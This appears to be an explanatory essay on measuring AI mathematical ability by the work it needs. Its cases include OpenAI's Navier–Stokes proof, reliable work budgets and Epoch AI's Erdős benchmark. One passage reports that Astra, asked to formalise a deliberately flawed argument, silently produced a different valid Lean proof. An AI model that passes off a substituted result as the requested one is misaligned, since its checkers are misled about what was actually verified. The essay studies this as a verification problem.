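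OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

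The result covers a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which is enough for two of the four versions of the problem that the Clay Institute accepts. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the result does not address the versions without a force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown without any force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that proof yet, and that a numerical certificate it depends on had not been released.

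### What people have checked

OpenAI published its proof as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrote part of the construction in a readable form and called OpenAI's work a major advance. *Part II* (2026), which followed in November, deals with the step in which rapid oscillations cancel an error left over from the first part.

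In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two proofs differ in several places. In one place, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite sum.

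Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked Astra to write that argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem in OpenAI's paper but not the paper's argument for it. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

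Whether the model "solved" Navier–Stokes therefore depends on what counts as success. If success means a formal proof of the theorem, the evidence is good, though the written argument still needs the checking that any other paper would get. If it means that mathematicians understand why the theorem is true, the work was only beginning in late 2026. As a practical test of understanding, Sunehag suggests asking whether the proof gives readers methods that reduce their work on related problems. He mentions two early signs that it might. Lei and Ren found a clearer model of the flow's inner core, and another paper, posted the day after OpenAI's release, used the theorem to prove a further result.

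### Why an unlimited budget proves nothing

A simple program could resolve many open problems if it had unlimited time. It would list every possible text in order of length, give each one to the proof checker, and stop at the first valid proof or disproof. It would eventually resolve every one of the 68 conjectures that can be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms. But finding a proof of just 100 characters, with 50 possible characters in each place, could take 50¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10¹⁷⁰.

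Requiring reliability rules out UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, because it almost never succeeds. But the listing program eventually solves every problem that has a proof or disproof, so we need a limit on its work to explain why nobody would say that it can do research mathematics.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a much better version, now called *universal search*. Instead of listing proofs, it runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce. A program that is l bits long gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the running time, so short programs get the most. If some program of length l finds a solution and checks it in t steps, the whole search needs at most about

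2ˡ · t steps.

The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the successful program, not on the size of the problem. So for any problem with checkable solutions, universal search is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, about as long as a short sentence, that factor is around 10³⁰¹.

### Ability as a curve

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich specifies a problem by its goal, environment and resource limits. On this view, resolving a conjecture on a $300 budget and resolving it on a $1,500 budget are different problems, and a model may be able to solve only the second.

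Eric Horvitz proposed another approach in 1987: describing a system's ability by how its performance changes with the resources it gets. This works well for *anytime algorithms*, which a user can stop at any moment to take the best answer so far. That answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. A program that plans a delivery round might have a usable route after a second and a shorter one after a minute.

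Searching for a formal proof is different, because a partial proof gets no credit. The chance of finishing still rises with the budget, so one can plot that chance instead. Each row of Astra's results is a very rough version of such a curve. For conjecture 74, the success rate rises from two in six at $100 to six in six at $300.

With a curve, evaluators also don't have to choose a single budget in advance. This matters when two systems' curves cross. One chess engine may play better with a second per move and another with a minute, so the result of comparing them at a single time limit would depend on which limit was chosen.

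### Counting the hints

A curve of success against work can mislead if one system gets more help than another. Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* therefore also fixes how much outside information about the task a system may receive. It defines a system's *grasp* of the task as the performance the system can reach at each work budget, given that fixed allowance. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level of performance the second can, with no more work. *Grind* is success through a large amount of work despite low grasp, and universal search is an extreme case.

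An example shows how much hints can matter. Suppose the answer is one of 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and the only way to find it is to try strings one at a time. Each bit that someone reveals halves the number of strings left:

least work in the worst case = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ checks after a hint of k bits.

Searching for a 20-bit answer may take 1,048,576 checks. A 10-bit hint reduces this to 1,024, and a 20-bit hint leaves only the answer to check. A tester who ignored the 10-bit hint could conclude that the solver had become a thousand times better.

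Fixing the allowance also rules out Harding and Sharadin's trick prompt, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", because it contains the whole answer. When the tester writes the prompts, this rule is easier to apply than Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. But it is hard to measure how many bits a hint in ordinary English provides, since "Try induction" might save a solver hours or no time.

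A system can already contain the results of earlier work. Sunehag gives the example of a chess engine's endgame table, which stores results for positions with few pieces left. Building the table takes a great deal of work, but looking up a result takes almost none. Training a language model also stores the products of earlier work. Giving the same model more computation moves it along its curve of performance against computation, while further training can change the curve.

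Testers need to know what a model has already seen. Once someone publishes a proof of one of the 68 conjectures, a later model may learn it in training and reproduce it. That model would need less work on the conjecture without being any better at finding proofs. Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on conjectures that were still unresolved when the models' training data ended.

### The budget for a 90% chance

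Sunehag's *reliable work budget* is the smallest budget within which a system reaches a required probability of success. Suppose a verifier can recognise success, and each attempt costs c, including the check, and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. For the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, to reach a required level r, k must be at least

ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p),

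rounded up to a whole number. The reliable work budget is then kc.

Sunehag compares success probabilities of 1/10 and 2/5. At p = 1/10, the chance that every attempt fails is 10.9% after 21 attempts (0.9²¹) and 9.8% after 22. At p = 2/5, it is 13.0% after four attempts and 7.8% after five. Reaching at least a 90% chance of success therefore requires a budget of 22c at p = 1/10 and 5c at p = 2/5.

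| Required chance of success | Budget at p = 1/10 | Budget at p = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7c | 2c |
| 90% | 22c | 5c |
| 99% | 44c | 10c |
| 99.9% | 66c | 14c |

Suppose two systems solve a problem with probability 2/5 and 1/10 on each independent attempt, and each attempt costs c. With a budget of 10c, the first has a 99% chance of solving it and the second has a 65% chance. But if the first system's attempts cost more than 4.4 times as much as the second's, a user who wants a 90% chance should prefer the second. Comparing pass@k would not show this, because pass@k ignores the cost of each attempt.

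How a user divides the budget also matters. Astra's six successes on conjecture 74 cost between $47 and $271, and two of them cost no more than $84. If a user stopped every attempt at $84 and started again, about one in three attempts would succeed, so a 90% chance of solving it would require six attempts, or $504. Letting one attempt run to $271 would apparently have been enough, since all six runs had succeeded by then.

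These estimates come from a handful of runs, and the budget needed to solve a problem reliably is very sensitive to errors in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Astra resolved conjecture 548 in one of three attempts. If p is 1/3 and each attempt costs $550, a 90% chance of resolving it costs $3,300. But one success in three attempts is compatible with any p from about 0.8% to 91%, so the true cost could be anywhere from $550 to about $150,000.

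### Whose work counts

The cost of a result also depends on where one draws the *system boundary*, which separates the system's own work from outside help. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, the staff helped the agents in several ways. They asked different groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem. About 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model with more training.

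The system can be defined as only the group of agents that found the proof, in which case the Euler solution and the collected ideas are hints from outside. It can also be defined as the whole effort, which produced that solution and those ideas itself. The budget then has to include the work of producing them, and should also include the work of the groups that pursued other versions of the problem. Either definition can be used, but it would be wrong to leave the solution and the ideas out of both the list of allowed hints and the budget.

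The staff also contributed information. They started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes when the Euler result made it look promising. A model that had to choose among the open problems alone might have spent far more.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude supplied key steps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the formal proof a day later. The result is good evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but it doesn't show what Claude would have needed to find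 the proof without him.

A budget for a large group of agents can limit elapsed time, which matters to someone in a hurry, or total agent time, which matters to whoever pays for the computers. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours use about a century of agent time. Sunehag points out that a group can beat any of its members and still need more total work than one system with the same combined resources, because its members have to coordinate. The 2.7 million messages are part of that extra work.

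### Speed, learning and information

Several other proposals connect ability with work. One, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures know-how by speed, so if two systems are equally correct, the faster one has more of it. This rule doesn't compare a fast system that is often wrong with a slow one that is usually right. The reliable work budget does compare them, provided that a verifier can catch the wrong answers.

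Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto argued in 2025 that time is the right measure for solvers that learn. Universal search can already solve any problem whose solution can be found and checked, so learning can only make it faster. They show that the best possible speed-up depends on how much information past data contain about the solution. Suppose universal search gives a useful method 2⁻³⁰ of its time, and training raises that share to 2⁻¹⁰. The search then becomes about a million times shorter. This is the same arithmetic as in Sunehag's example, with training supplying 20 bits instead of a hint. Achille and Soatto also warn that a huge model with enough time could do well on benchmarks by brute force, without insight.

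Lutati approaches the question from the other side, with a lower limit on work that depends on how much information a solver gains at each step. The reasoning behind such limits is familiar from guessing games. Picking out one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits of information. If no step can provide more than b bits, the solver needs at least

(log₂ N) / b steps.

A question that rules out half the remaining candidates provides one bit of information, so 20 such questions can identify one candidate in a million. Ruling out a single candidate in a million provides only about 0.0000014 bits. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects therefore gives a blind search very little information. An error message that shows where a proof fails can provide far more.

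All these proposals include work in their account of ability, but they serve different purposes. Lutati's limit applies to any solver that gains information at a given rate, and Achille and Soatto explain what learning can save. Someone deciding whether to pay for an attempt needs the reliable work budget, because it can be estimated from runs of a particular system.

### When checking is the expensive part

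The calculation of 22c and 5c assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that its cost is part of c. Lean nearly meets the first condition. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker, Comparator, that accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from the permitted axioms. They still had to trust that the Lean statement matched Erdős's problem, so Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had written for the benchmark.

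Writing the proof in Lean adds to the cost, though. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised in Lean. A model might find a proof for $50 and then reach its budget limit while formalising it. The benchmark would record that as a failure, so its scores probably understate how often models find a correct argument.

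Without Lean, people have to check the proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test of research problems with unpublished solutions, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 written submissions. If each submission takes an expert a week, checking 22 attempts at one problem could take 22 weeks of expert time, however cheap the model is to run. The useful measure is then closer to the success rate on one attempt.

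### When the price changes

Dollars are an unstable unit for measuring ability, though they are convenient for buyers. Epoch AI didn't know Astra's prices when it ran its test, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Another attempt disproved the conjecture about distinct sums within the nominal $300 limit, but it actually cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left it out of Astra's score.

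At Sol's prices, the same attempt would have cost a little over $200, and Astra would have scored three out of 68 instead of two. A price cut could therefore make the model count as able to resolve another conjecture without any change to its weights or its work. The mistake may also have affected how Astra worked, since the tool that showed its remaining budget used the wrong prices.

Price changes don't affect token counts, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Counting arithmetic operations would be better for comparing models, though AI companies rarely publish enough information to do it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with more than 700 proofs in October 2026, says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. That is hard to compare with the $300 in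 Epoch AI's test. A claim about cost should at least give the date, the prices and the number of tokens, so that others can convert it.

### Problems nobody has tried

A reliable work budget applies to the tasks on which someone has measured p. If Astra needs $271 for conjecture 74, that figure is almost no help in predicting the cost of conjecture 75. Complexity classes such as BPP, by contrast, limit running time on every input. No such limit is known for a language model. Some conjectures might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and no budget would be enough for those.

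The 68 conjectures are also a poor sample of mathematics. Bloom chose them for their interest and apparent difficulty, and seven concern one type of set that he particularly likes, so one new idea might resolve all seven. On a broader collection of Erdős problems, AI attempts recorded by January 2026 had succeeded only 1 or 2% of the time, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). That rate is close to Astra's 3% on the hard list, but it comes from older models working on easier problems.

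A system's failures are an even less reliable guide to what newer systems can do, and Astra's were out of date within two months. After the first round of tests, 63 of the 68 conjectures remained open despite attempts that cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of those.
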